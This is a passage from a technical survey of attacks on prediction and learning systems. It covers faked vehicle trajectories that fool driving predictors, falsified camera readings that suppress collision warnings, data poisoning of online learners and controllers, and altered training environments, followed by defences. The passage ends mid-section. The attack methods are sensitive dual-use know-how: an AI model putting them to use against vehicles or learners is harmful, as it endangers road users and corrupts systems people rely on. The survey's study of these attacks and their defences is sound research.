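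In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the join between the altered path and the car's true next position. They first find the positions that would mislead the predictor most, then simulate a car that steers toward a point ahead on the path through those positions and finally toward its true next position. This raised the predictor's average error by 120% and its final error by 82%.

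Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) let the attack change the future path as well as the past one. Both paths must obey the vehicle model, and the future path must stay within 0.9 m of the original, so that a car that was turning left still turns left. Their data come from a driving simulator in which 16 people made 1,024 left turns across the path of an oncoming automated car. Trajectron++ was given 1.2 seconds of each approach and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The table gives the results of attacks designed to increase the average error.

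| What the attack changes | Average forecast error | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions, without vehicle limits | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² |
| Past positions, within the data's limits | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Past driving actions | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Past and future driving actions, with the future path constrained | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

No car could follow the paths in the second and third rows. They arise because of the high sampling rate. With ten readings a second, moving a single position by 0.15 m changes the implied acceleration around it by 30 m/s². The same shift would change it by only 1.2 m/s² with two readings a second, and would look harmless.

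However, the last row doesn't give the worst case. Under the same constraints, an attack aimed at the final error produced an *average* error of 0.58 m, more than twice that of the attack aimed at the average. When aimed at the average, the search had evidently stopped at a poor local solution, as iLQR did in the environment with two resting levels. An assessor should try several objectives and starting points before calling a predictor robust.

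The vehicle model can also permit motion that a real car could not achieve. Schumann and colleagues allow curvatures up to 0.2 per metre, a turn of 5 m radius. At 10 m/s, this turn requires a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can provide. Their paths stayed gentle on average, but an assessor should limit the sideways acceleration $v^2\kappa$ as well as $a$ and $\kappa$.

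Their second attack hides a collision by searching for a future path that hits the automated car and a past path that keeps the forecast looking normal. It succeeded in 72% of cases, and the most altered point of the past path moved by less than 0.1 m on average. Such a small change makes the result harder to interpret, because a driver who approaches normally and swerves at the last moment gives a predictor nothing to detect. The 72% may therefore mostly measure how often a car can reach another within 1.2 seconds.

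### An attack that needs only yes or no

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) presents an attack that relies only on whether a candidate path fools the predictor, for example by shifting the forecast at least 2 m to the left. It needs no gradients or numerical score. The attack starts from a random path that fools the predictor, usually a wild one. Each round takes a random step that keeps the distance from the original path about the same, then a step toward the original, and accepts only moves that still fool the predictor. The path moves along the boundary between success and failure until it can get no closer to normal driving.

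This suits an adversary whose victim acts at a threshold, a behaviour that a quadratic cost represents badly. With up to 1,000 queries per scene, the attack faked a manoeuvre in 76% to 81% of cases when the predictor had no map, and in 41% when it had one. Versions meant to increase error in general multiplied the average error by 1.9 to 4.2, and Li and colleagues report that they changed the path by no more than 0.45 m. The search ignores vehicle limits and relies on staying close to the original path, but a faked manoeuvre counts as a success only if the resulting path also satisfies a vehicle model.

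Each yes-or-no answer in the experiments comes from comparing the predictor's output with the true future path, and an attack uses a thousand such answers for the same scene. An adversary on the road would get only one try per scene, so watching whether a driverless car brakes would not be enough. In practice, the adversary would need a copy of the predictor or a similar one.

Four of the studies attacked Trajectron++ with a map on nuScenes, which gives a rough comparison.

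| Attack | Average error before | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.69 m | 6.81 m |
| Cao and colleagues | 1.88 m | 3.20 m |
| Yin and colleagues | 1.99 m | 5.34 m |
| Li and colleagues | 1.99 m | 4.05 m |

The errors have not grown steadily since 2022, and there is no reason to expect that they would, since the attacks are subject to different limits and the last one is designed to find the smallest change that works instead of the largest error. The values in the "before" column also differ by up to 43% for what is nominally the same predictor and dataset, so percentages from different papers are not comparable.

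### Deceiving a collision warning through its camera

*Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, including Zhu, 2020) uses MPC to attack an older kind of predictor, the Kalman filter, in a system that warns a human driver when the car ahead gets too close. The adversary falsifies camera readings, so this is a measurement attack.

The system tracks the car ahead with a Kalman filter. The state that it estimates holds the car's relative distance, speed and acceleration, along the road and across it. At each step the filter predicts the next state from the last estimate, $\hat x = A\bar x$, and then corrects it with the new readings $y$:

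$$\bar x = \hat x + H(y - C\hat x), \qquad H = \hat\Sigma C^\top(C\hat\Sigma C^\top + \Psi)^{-1}.$$

Here $C\hat x$ is the predicted sensor readings, $\hat\Sigma$ describes the uncertainty of the filter's prediction, and $\Psi$ describes the sensor noise. If the prediction is uncertain and sensor noise is low, $H$ is large and the estimate follows the readings closely. Part of any false reading carries over into the next step's estimate. The filter is therefore a linear system that an adversary can steer by changing the readings.

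The warning light is green if the gap is constant or growing, yellow if it is shrinking but still safe, and red if it is smaller than $1.2v + v^2/0.8g$, where $v$ is the closing speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the distance closed during a reaction time of 1.2 seconds, and the second is the braking distance. The adversary can alter the camera's readings but not the radar's. It minimises the sum of its squared changes, plus large penalties whenever the light is not the one it wants.

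In the main test, run on data from the driving simulator CARLA, a car at 27 m/s approaches another at 17 m/s. Without an attack, the driver starts braking 14.6 m away and needs 12.8 m to avoid a crash. The adversary turns the first ten red lights green, which delays braking by half a second, to a distance of 9.6 m, and the cars crash. By the braking formula that gives the 12.8 m, they would collide at a relative speed of about 5 m/s. Changing the first four lights would have been enough to cause a crash.

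Planning ahead helped the adversary here too. An adversary that began 1.25 seconds early controlled all ten lights, with a sum of squared changes of about 4,400. One that began at the first red light missed one of the ten and needed 7,100. A greedy adversary that always pushed the readings as far as they would go, also starting 1.25 seconds early, used about 130,000 and changed 23 earlier lights that it should have left alone. These sums add squared distances in metres to squared speeds in metres per second, so the adversary's preference for altering speed over distance depends partly on the units.

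### A false reading against a real manoeuvre

To turn all ten lights green, the adversary had to be able to overstate the relative speed by about 18 m/s in a single camera reading, because the radar readings stayed accurate. This is easy to do on a computer if the adversary has access to the data. But anyone comparing the sensors would easily notice it, since the camera would show the gap growing at 8 m/s while the radar showed it shrinking at 10 m/s.

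A real car's speed can't jump like this. Accelerating at 3 m/s², the car gains 0.15 m/s between readings and takes 3.3 seconds to go from 17 to 27 m/s. It can then hold that speed without accelerating further, and the readings from all the sensors are consistent. But once the car ahead is going at 27 m/s, the gap has stopped shrinking, so the green light is correct and there is no impending crash for the manoeuvre to hide.

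On the road, the opposite attack, a false red light, amounts to sudden braking. With a gap of 25 m, a red light requires a closing speed of about 10 m/s, so the car ahead would have to brake hard, and the warning would then be justified. The car behind might still be hit from the rear, but the cause would be the braking, which drivers could do to each other long before there were predictors.

State attacks are therefore most useful against predictors that infer intentions. A Kalman filter mainly estimates a car's position and speed, and accurate readings keep that estimate close to the truth, apart from a short lag. A trajectory predictor also predicts what the driver will do next. A driver can make that prediction wrong by steering half a metre to the side, even though every reading is accurate.

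### When a wrong forecast causes harm

A forecast can cause harm only when a planner acts on it. Suppose that a car 1.7 m wide drives in the middle of a lane 3.7 m wide, leaving 1 m on each side, and a driverless car in the next lane brakes whenever it predicts that this car will cross the line between them. A forecast that is wrong by 1.1 m toward the driverless car makes it brake, but an error of 0.9 m does not. An error of 3 m in the other direction doesn't make it brake either, though it raises the average error far more.

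Two cases in Zhang and colleagues show that small increases in forecast error can seriously affect a driverless car's response. In one, the other car drove straight on but wove by up to 0.5 m. The average forecast deviation rose from 0.18 to 1.27 m, less than half a lane, but the forecast path crossed the driverless car's own. The planned braking was 12 m/s², more than most road cars can achieve, so in practice the car would make a full emergency stop. In another, the adversary disguised a real lane change. The deviation rose only from 0.61 to 1.22 m, but the driverless car recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds later than it otherwise would have.

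Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give this idea a general form. Their October 2026 review covers world models, which are learned models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. They call an error *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as which plans are feasible, how the safest ones rank or which action the planner selects. For a model $M$, a changed model $M'$, an internal state $z$ and a set of candidate plans $\mathcal{A}$,

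$$\mathrm{DCE}(M, M') = \mathbf{1}\big[G(M, z, \mathcal{A}) \neq G(M', z, \mathcal{A})\big],$$

where $G$ lists those safety-relevant facts, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the lists differ and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the planner, the situation and the constraints, so the same forecast error can matter in one car and not in another.

The definition compares two models in the same state, but a state attack changes the state and not the model. An assessor can adapt the definition by comparing the driverless car's plan with the plan it would have chosen if it had known the adversary's actual future path. If the two plans are equally safe, the attack has achieved nothing, however large the forecast error. This comparison also avoids having to decide which future counts as the truth. AdvDO's planning-aware measures are a partial substitute, but they rely on how the planning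 cost responds to small changes in the forecast, so they can miss a threshold that only a larger change would cross.

Cao and colleagues connected their attack to two planners. One is rule-based and keeps to the middle of the lane, and the other uses model predictive control (MPC) and can swerve. Each planner either followed a single six-second plan or made a new plan every half second.

| Outcome in 150 scenes | Rules, one plan | MPC, one plan | Rules, replanning | MPC, replanning |
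|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 26 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Left the road | 0 | 43 | 0 | 23 |

The rule-based planner crashed more often because it couldn't dodge oncoming cars, but it never left the road. Replanning roughly halved most of the figures, which fits the finding that a false forecast is hard to sustain. The table doesn't show how the planners performed without an attack, so an assessor can't tell from it how many of these outcomes the attack caused.

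### What has happened only in simulation

Wang and colleagues distinguish between evidence about a model's predictions, plans, executed behaviour and long-term operation. They warn that a finding at one of these stages does not automatically hold at the next. The studies of driving differ in how far through these stages their evidence extends.

| Study | Furthest effect | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Crash after late braking | Simulated sensors and a simple model of the driver |
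| Zhang and colleagues | Driverless car brakes | Baidu's Apollo 6.0 software in a simulator |
| Cao and colleagues | Collisions and road departures | Simulated car among replayed traffic |
| Yin and colleagues | Forecast error | Recorded traffic |
| Schumann and colleagues | Paths that would collide | Recordings from a driving simulator |
| Li and colleagues | Forecast error | Recorded traffic |

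None of these studies put an adversarial driver on a road. The closest physical evidence in the review by Wang and colleagues comes from Lou and colleagues, who placed objects near a parked vehicle to confuse a laser scanner. This made the vehicle's recent motion look different in the scanner's data, which changed the forecasts and plans. The vehicle stayed parked, so this was a measurement attack by physical means, and no car carried out the altered plans.

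Replayed traffic also distorts the collision counts. In one of AdvDO's scenes, the driverless car stops for no reason and the car behind runs into it. The car behind follows a recording and can't brake in response, whereas a real driver might have stopped in time or swerved into someone else.

The 2026 attack uses two old predictors, GRIP++ (2019) and Trajectron++ (2020), so its success rates may not hold for the cars now on the road. Assessing a current system would require running the attack on that system's own predictor and planner, with other drivers who react.

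## When the predictor is retrained on the manipulated environment

Owners usually refit their forecasters periodically because old weights lose accuracy as the world changes. If an adversary is manipulating the environment during a refit, the new weights will describe the manipulated environment, even though the training data are accurate. All figures for the running example in this section are new calculations.

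### The weights join the state

In Zhu's formulation of data poisoning, the learner's weights are the state and the adversary picks the training examples directly. A state attacker can pick them only by pushing the environment, so the environment's state has to stay in the problem as well. In the running example, let the forecast be $c_t + \theta_t x_t$, and suppose that the learner reduces its squared error by one gradient step after every observation, with learning rate $\eta$. The joint dynamics are

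$$x_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = x_{t+1} - c_t - \theta_t x_t,$$
$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \eta\, e_{t+1}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, e_{t+1}x_t.$$

The state now consists of three numbers, $x_t$, $c_t$ and $\theta_t$, and a single push changes all of them. Starting from a state of 2 and the original weights, a push of −0.5 lowers the next forecast by 0.30 if the weights are fixed. With $\eta = 0.1$ it lowers it by 0.49, because the learner also updates the weights in response to the unexpectedly low value. The environment then recovers half of the deviation at each step, but the weights stay changed until new errors correct them.

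These equations multiply $\theta_t$ and $e_{t+1}$ by the state, so the joint system is nonlinear even though the environment and the forecaster are each linear. The adversary therefore needs a method such as MPC instead of LQR.

### Refitting usually makes a lasting attack cheaper

Suppose the owner occasionally refits the forecaster on a long stretch of recent data. An adversary who pushes by −0.5 at every step turns the environment into $x_{t+1} = 0.5 + 0.5x_t + w_t$, which settles at 1. A forecaster fitted to these data learns $0.5 + 0.5x_t$ and correctly predicts 1. The attack uses only 30% of the push energy needed against the fixed forecaster, where a forecast of exactly 1 took a push of −0.917 at every step.

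For a target $y$, the adversary needs a push of $0.833y - 1.75$ against the fixed forecaster and $0.5y - 1$ against the refitted one.

| Target forecast | Push, fixed forecaster | Push, refitted forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.917 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.083 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2.2 | 0.083 | 0.1 |
| 2.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

After refitting, the attack takes more effort only for targets between about 2.06 and 2.25. The fixed forecaster already predicts 2.1 without an attack, so its error reduces the effort needed to reach these targets, and refitting removes that error. For more distant targets, the fixed forecaster predicts that the state will drift back toward 2.25, so the adversary has to overshoot. The refitted forecaster predicts that the state will stay where the adversary holds it.

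Distant forecasts also become easier to manipulate after refitting, for the same reason. A forecaster that predicts no change over one step also predicts no change over five steps. Raising the fixed forecaster's five-step forecast by 0.3, to 2.53, took a push of 1.93. After refitting, it takes a push of 0.27, which uses about a fiftieth of the energy.

If the owner refits the monitor on the same data, the monitor stops detecting the attack. Under a push of −0.5, the residual from the true dynamics gives 12.5 nats of evidence per step, but the residual from the refitted dynamics averages zero.

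If the training data include a period before the attack, the forecaster also overestimates how long deviations persist. Suppose half of a long window comes from the normal environment, where the state is near 2, and half from the manipulated one, where it is near 1. Least squares fits one line to both clusters and gives the latest value a weight of 0.97, although deviations in both periods halved at every step. Until the older data leave the window, a brief push that moves the state by 0.1 moves the five-step forecast by 0.088, compared with 0.008 before the attack.

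The retrained forecaster is also wrong after the adversary stops pushing, because the environment returns to 2 and the forecaster predicts 1.5 there. An adversary who wants low forecasts can therefore push during the training period and get them afterward, until the next refit.

### A threshold at which a learner fails

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, study an adversary who alters only the record. A "teacher" model represents the environment and supplies a stream of inputs with correct labels. A "student" model of the same design learns from the stream by gradient descent. The attacker intercepts each batch and replaces the true label $y$ with

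$$y^\dagger = (1-a)\,y + a\,y^*,$$

where $y^*$ is the label that the attacker wants the student to predict. The attacker chooses $a$ for each batch to minimise the expected value of

$$\sum_{\mu}\gamma^{\mu}\left[\tfrac12\,\overline{(\text{student} - \text{target})^2} + \tfrac12\,C E\, a_\mu^2\right].$$

The bar denotes an average over batch $\mu$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. $E$ is the mean squared difference between target and true labels, and $C$ is the penalty for altering labels. This is a control problem with the student's weights as the state.

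For a linear student and very large batches, if the attacker keeps $a$ constant, the student settles a fraction $a$ of the way from the teacher to the target. The cost per step is then proportional to $(1-a)^2 + Ca^2$, which is smallest at the long-run solution, $a = 1/(1+C)$.

If the attacker tries to reverse every label in a two-class problem, the student's weights become $(C-1)/(C+1)$ times the teacher's. This factor is 0.048 at $C = 1.1$ and −0.053 at $C = 0.9$, so the student's numerical output barely changes, but its sign flips. Because the classifier uses only the sign, accuracy drops from 100% to zero as $C$ falls past 1. (The paper's formula for accuracy reverses this step, but its derivation and experiments match the description here.) A numerical forecast has no such jump, but a planner that brakes when a forecast crosses a threshold can introduce one.

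Margiotta and colleagues found similar collapses when four kinds of model learned to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s or photographs of cats from dogs. Small batches made the collapse more gradual but helped the attacker. At $C = 1$, by their formula, the student moves halfway to the target with very large batches and three-quarters of the way with single examples, even though the average $a$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With single examples, the attacker can concentrate on those that move the student most. If it can alter only a fraction $\rho$ of each large batch, the effective value of $C$ rises to $C/\rho$.

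### How far ahead the adversary must look

Margiotta and colleagues also report that greedy attacks did nearly as well as attacks by an adversary who knew all future data. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) had found greedy attacks much weaker in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, where the attacker also alters only the training data. Greedy attacks were barely better than no attack in all ten of their tests on real data. In an artificial test, the attacker's cost (lower is better for the attacker) was 3,643 without an attack, 3,372 with the greedy attack, 1,265 with MPC and 1,256 when the attacker knew all future data.

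The two papers mean different things by "greedy". The 2019 paper's attacker counts only the immediate cost. With a learning rate of 0.01, one altered example barely changes the model, so a large alteration never seems worthwhile. The 2023 paper's attacker also looks one step ahead and multiplies the next miss by a weight calibrated on simulated data. For the linear learner in the artificial experiments, the theoretical value of this weight is 50, roughly the number of steps that a change to the model lasts. The 2023 result therefore shows that an attacker can avoid most of the computation while still taking the future into account.

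An impatient adversary can also waste energy when the forecaster is refitted periodically. Suppose the owner of the running example's forecaster refits it every month on that month's data alone, and the adversary insists on a forecast of exactly 1 throughout. In the first month it pushes by −0.917. The refitted forecaster then predicts such low values that a push of −0.083 is enough in the second month, but refitting on that month's data raises its predictions again, and the third month takes −0.917. The pushes keep alternating, whereas those in the greedy attack on the fixed third-order forecaster kept growing. The forecast stays at 1 while the environment swings between 0.17 and 1.83. An adversary who accepts a forecast of 1.5 in the first month can push by −0.5 every month and hit the target from the second month on, using 41% less energy over later months than the impatient one.

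### Can the learner ignore the pushes?

Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes*, ask when a learner can recover a system's true dynamics from one record of its states. In their model the attack enters the dynamics, as in a state attack, so the environment itself changes and the record of it is accurate. Least squares handles noise that averages zero, but attacks that consistently push in one direction bias its estimate. Minimising the sum of absolute errors is more like taking a median, and it recovers the dynamics if attacks hit fewer than half of the steps and there is no other noise.

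Kim and Lavaei prove that when noise and attacks are both present, an adversary can defeat any method that minimises a single convex function of the errors. They propose first using absolute errors to find and discard suspicious steps, then applying least squares to the rest. This works best when the attacks are large compared with the noise.

These guarantees don't cover an adversary who pushes at every step. Under a push of −0.5, the running example would produce the same data as an untouched environment with a constant of 0.5, so no estimator could tell them apart. To push at fewer than half of the steps, the adversary could push by −1.5 at every third step, which would keep the average state at 1 but use three times the energy.

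*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) gives a related limit for falsified training data. The learner in the paper learns a sequence of tasks and limits how far each one can move its weights. If an attacker shifts the data in a fixed share of the tasks, no setting of those limits guarantees convergence, because the shifts look like genuine changes in the tasks. The learner can still converge if the attacker corrupts only a fixed number of tasks, or adds bounded noise without a shift. A state attack makes the problem harder because the change in the data reflects a genuine change in the environment.

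Even if the learner can't identify the attack, its owner may be able to limit the damage. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches the learner and replaces each incoming data point with probability $\epsilon$. For any function $\Lambda$ of the weights $\theta$, the attacker's long-run average gain is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\;\mathbb{E}[\Lambda(\theta')] + \ell(\theta) - \Lambda(\theta),$$

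where $z$ is the false data point, $\theta'$ the updated weights and $\ell$ the attacker's gain at one step. The difficulty is finding a $\Lambda$ that gives a useful bound, which Bose and colleagues do for estimating averages and for linear classifiers.

For example, a learner might track an average by $\theta' = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$ while the attacker wants the estimate to be high, so $\ell(\theta) = \theta$. Choosing $\Lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$ cancels every term in $\theta$ and leaves a bound of $\epsilon z_{\max} + (1-\epsilon)m$, where $m$ is the true mean. When the true mean is 0 and the learner rejects values above 10, an attacker who replaces 5% of the points can't push the average estimate above 0.5, however they adapt. The bound doesn't apply directly to state attacks, because it relies on the genuine data keeping the same distribution.

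### Controllers designed from poisoned data

Some engineers design controllers from recorded data without first estimating a model. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* how an attacker can make every such design fail. The attacker alters only the stored record of an experiment, so that a system with dynamics matrix $A$ appears to have the matrix $A + \delta I$.

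In the running example, the controller adds $K$ times the state's deviation from its resting value at each step, so the true deviation is multiplied by $0.5 + K$. With $\delta = -2$, the multiplier estimated from the record is $-1.5 + K$. The designer needs this estimate to lie between −1 and 1, and so chooses $K$ between 0.5 and 2.5. The true multiplier then lies between 1 and 3, so every design that looks acceptable makes deviations grow. The choice that looks ideal, $K = 1.5$, doubles them at each step, whereas without a controller they would have halved.

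The general proof is the same. A stabilising design puts all the apparent eigenvalues inside a circle of radius 1, and the true ones differ from them by $\delta$. If $|\delta|$ is at least 2, all the true eigenvalues lie outside the circle. With a smaller $|\delta|$, some designs would stabilise both the apparent and the true system. The attacker needs the recorded states and inputs, but not $A$ or the design method. An earlier paper, *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021), found that small, carefully chosen changes to a dataset can also make the controlled system unstable, but finding those changes requires solving a difficult optimisation problem.

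The attack by Digge and colleagues makes large changes to the record. In the running example, an initial deviation of 0.1 would grow to about 44 after 15 steps in the falsified record, ignoring the experiment's own inputs. A designer who knew the system was stable would notice this growth.

A state attacker could produce the same misleading data without falsifying any measurements, by pushing the environment by −2 times its deviation during the experiment and then stopping. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle mainly for defence. An attacker watches a system to learn the most damaging feedback to apply, and the defender temporarily changes how the real system behaves. In one example, deviations normally fade at a rate of 1, and the best attack would make the system unstable. The defender adds feedback that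 raises the rate to 5.1 while the attacker is learning. The attacker concludes that strong feedback isn't worth the effort and settles on weak feedback, so the real system stays stable, with deviations fading at a rate of 0.8.

Any learning method that finds the optimum gives the same answer, because the data correctly describe the altered system. Fotiadis and colleagues add that an adversary could use the same mathematics against an owner who is learning a controller, which would be a state attack on training.

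### Agents trained in an altered environment

A victim who knows how the adversary altered the training environment may be able to reverse the change. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, prevent this by making the alteration random. In their example, one side sends drones to probe whether the other has strong air defences. The defending side decides at random whether to show strong defences throughout the probing, borrowing them if necessary. If both choices are equally likely whatever its real defences are, the probing side learns nothing about them, even if it knows the scheme.

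Lu and colleagues prove that the victim's expected loss is at least $\epsilon P_e$, where $P_e$ is the probability that the best possible guess about the true environment is wrong, and $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on the loss from using any policy other than the right one. If two environments are equally likely and training reveals nothing about which is the true one, $P_e$ is one half. In an example with three states and three actions, the victim lost 44.3% of the value it could have earned.

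Some of their experiments alter the environment, and others alter only the agent's observations. In a grid world, the attacker changes how often the agent slips sideways during training, so the agent correctly observes an altered world. In a cart-and-pole balancing task, the attacker adds a constant error to the observations without changing the cart. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, manipulate both rewards and state transitions during training, and show in a maze that the attacker can estimate useful changes from samples without knowing the environment's dynamics.

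"Invincible" applies only to what the victim can learn during training. The proof assumes that the victim's policy stays fixed afterward. If the victim kept learning in the true environment, it could discover which environment it was in.

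## Making the attack more expensive

A defender can make a state attack more expensive by changing the problem the adversary must solve. The table groups the main defences by which item of Chen and Zhu's problem each one changes.

| Item | Defence | What the defender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| $F$: how pushes enter the environment | Fewer access points, limits on the size of pushes | Honest uses of the same access |
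| $C$: how forecasts respond to the state | Less weight on recent values, training against attacks | Accuracy when a change is real |
| $Q$: which values matter | Acting on an average or over a longer period | Speed |
| $R$: the price of a push | Monitoring, taxes, penalties | False alarms, costs for honest users |

All figures for the running example and its variants are new calculations.

### Limiting what the adversary can move

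Zhu suggested in 2018 that limiting the adversary's controllability over the learner might be a generic defence. The suggestion is one line long and includes no method. Against a state attack, this defence would mean limiting where, when or how hard anyone can push the environment.

Guarding some access points raises the energy an attack needs far more than guarding others. Suppose an adversary can push at five points. A constant push of 1 at the first point eventually raises the forecast by 1.2, while the same push at any other point raises it by 0.3. If the adversary can use all five points, holding the forecast 0.3 too high takes an energy of 0.05 per step. Guarding the first point raises the energy to 0.25, while guarding all four of the others raises it only to 0.0625.

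The defender can also cap the size of a push, which limits any lasting shift in the forecast. But a cap also restricts people who have honest reasons to act. A limit on gas purchases that stops a manipulator might also stop a utility that needs extra gas in a cold week. A limit per account does little if one person can open many accounts.

### Deciding in advance what to protect

A defender with a small budget has to choose what to guard before knowing who will attack or why. Alfeld and colleagues solved a version of this problem in 2017. In their version, Bob, the forecaster, commits to a defence before Alice attacks. He can verify one day's value, which prevents her from falsifying it. He knows how large her changes can be, but not which forecast she wants.

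Bob can plan as if Alice simply wants to move his forecasts as far as possible. Alfeld and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as considering every goal she might have, because this is one of those goals and no other can lead to more damage.

Their example is a forecaster that uses Wednesday's and Thursday's prices, with a weight of 1.5 on the latest price and −1 on the one before. Changes to the two prices alter the forecasts for Friday and Saturday through the matrix

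$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1.5 \\ -1.5 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the first column is for Wednesday and the second for Thursday. If the squares of Alice's changes add up to at most 1, the largest total squared change in the forecasts is the square of $M$'s largest singular value, about 6.9. Verifying a day removes its column. This leaves a worst case of 3.8 if Bob verifies Wednesday and 3.25 if he verifies Thursday, so he should verify Thursday.

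Alfeld and colleagues then fitted forecasters of order 5 to about a month of prices from each of ten futures markets. Verifying the best day reduced the worst-case loss over seven forecasts by 78% to 97%. In every market the best day was the latest one, which also had the largest weight. Neither pattern holds for all forecasters. Among 10,000 randomly generated ones, the best day was the latest in 49% of cases, the one with the largest weight in 55%, and neither in 24%.

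Preventing pushes on a given day, for example by suspending trading, is the nearest equivalent against a state attack to verifying that day's value. It protects less because the effects of earlier pushes carry over. In the running example, the forecaster uses only the latest value, so verifying that value would stop a falsifier completely. But blocking a state attacker's last push only raises the energy needed from 0.19 to 0.75 for a shift of 0.3 in one forecast. The energy rises by a factor of $1/a^2$, where $a$ is the environment's persistence, so at a persistence of 0.95 the block adds only 11%. Bob's method of planning for the worst case still works if $M$ lists the effects of pushes on forecasts instead of the effects of false records.

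### Occasional trusted readings

Cryptography can protect readings on their way to the predictor. The sender attaches a short code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and the receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. This can be hard to do for every reading in a car, because a message on the basic version of the standard network holds only 64 bits of data.

Jovanov and Pajic prove that occasional authentication keeps the estimation error bounded against an attacker who wants to stay hidden. This holds even if the attacker controls every sensor's messages and knows the authentication schedule. When a true reading arrives, any large gap between the estimate and the real state produces a large residual, so the attacker has to keep the gap small. The authenticated readings must come in blocks, with a limit on the time between blocks. The required length of a block is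 the number of eigenvalues of absolute value 1 or more, or the number of successive readings needed to work out the state, whichever is smaller.

In a simulation of vehicle tracking with 100 readings a second, Jovanov and Pajic set an error limit of about half a metre in position and half a metre per second in speed. Without authentication, a hidden attacker could push the error past this limit within four readings. Authenticating one reading in 30 kept the error within the limit, but authenticating one in 35 did not. In a second example, a cruise control system stayed within its limit with two authenticated readings in every 20.

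The attacker in this theorem only adds false data to readings. Authentication doesn't make a state attack any harder, because if an adversary holds the running example's state at 2.5, the authenticated reading is also 2.5. Authentication can still help with diagnosis. If the residuals look wrong and the messages are authentic, the defender can rule out tampering on the network but not at the sensor, since a thermometer that someone has warmed still sends authentic messages.

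### A forecaster that responds less

Alfeld and colleagues point out that Bob's action can also be a choice among several models. This does work against state attacks, because the adversary has to move the state further if Bob picks a model whose forecast depends less on the current state.

Suppose that the owner of the running example's forecaster corrects its constant, so that it predicts 2 at a state of 2, and then chooses how strongly it should respond to deviations:

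$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = 2 + c\,(x_t - 2).$$

The table shows the result for several weights $c$. The typical error is the root mean square error without an attack. The last column gives the average error after a real rise in the environment's normal level from 2 to 2.5.

| Weight $c$ | Typical error | Energy per step to hold the forecast 0.3 too high | Error after a real rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
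| 0.6 | 0.101 | 0.0625 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.36 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.115 | Impossible | 0.50 |

A weight of 0.5 is the most accurate in normal conditions. Halving it quadruples the energy an attack needs and increases the typical error by only 4%. A small reduction adds even less error relative to the energy it adds, because accuracy barely changes near its best value. Going from 0.5 to 0.45 raises the energy by 23% and the error by 0.2%. The owner needs to keep the lower weight when refitting, since ordinary least squares would choose 0.5 again.

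A weight of 0.25 makes the forecast less accurate when the environment really changes. After the rise, the forecast is off by 0.375 instead of 0.25. A steady push of 0.25 gives the same readings as a real rise of 0.5, so no weight can make the forecaster both ignore the attack and follow the real change.

This defence is much less attractive in a persistent environment. At a persistence of 0.95, the most accurate weight is also 0.95. Halving it still quadruples the energy an attack needs, but increases the typical error by 82%. That energy was tiny to begin with, so the defender loses the most accuracy where attacks need the least energy.

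Averaging over recent values raises the energy needed for a brief attack but not for a lasting one. Suppose the forecaster spreads its weight of 0.5 equally over the last five values. Shifting a single forecast by 0.3 then takes an energy of 0.61 instead of 0.27, and the typical error rises by 11%. Holding the forecast 0.3 too high still takes 0.09 per step, because the weights still add up to 0.5.

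### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a model's training data, so that the model learns to respond correctly to them. Zhu describes this as a control problem much like data poisoning, except that the defender chooses the examples.

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested such training against a simple state attack. The victim is an agent that controls two cooks in the video game Overcooked and earns points by serving soup. Before the game starts, the adversary makes up to three changes to the kitchen, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Each change must be one that could occur in normal play. The agent sees the altered kitchen correctly, and the adversary does nothing after the game starts. Objects stay where they are until a cook moves them, so a single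 early change can affect the whole game.

Wang and Liu find harmful changes without playing out every possibility. They record ordinary games and use the agent's gradients to estimate how much each possible change would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions. They then discard changes the agent often met in normal play and combine the most harmful of the rest.

An agent that scores almost nothing in an altered kitchen gets too little reward to learn from. Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), therefore first trains the agent by imitation to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the normal one. The agent then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning in a mix of normal, randomly altered and adversarially altered kitchens.

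They compared BAT with three alternatives in six kitchens. One was additional ordinary training, and another was ordinary training that started from the same mixture of kitchens. The third, RADIAL, is designed to make an agent resist small changes to its input. The table gives the scores averaged over the six kitchens.

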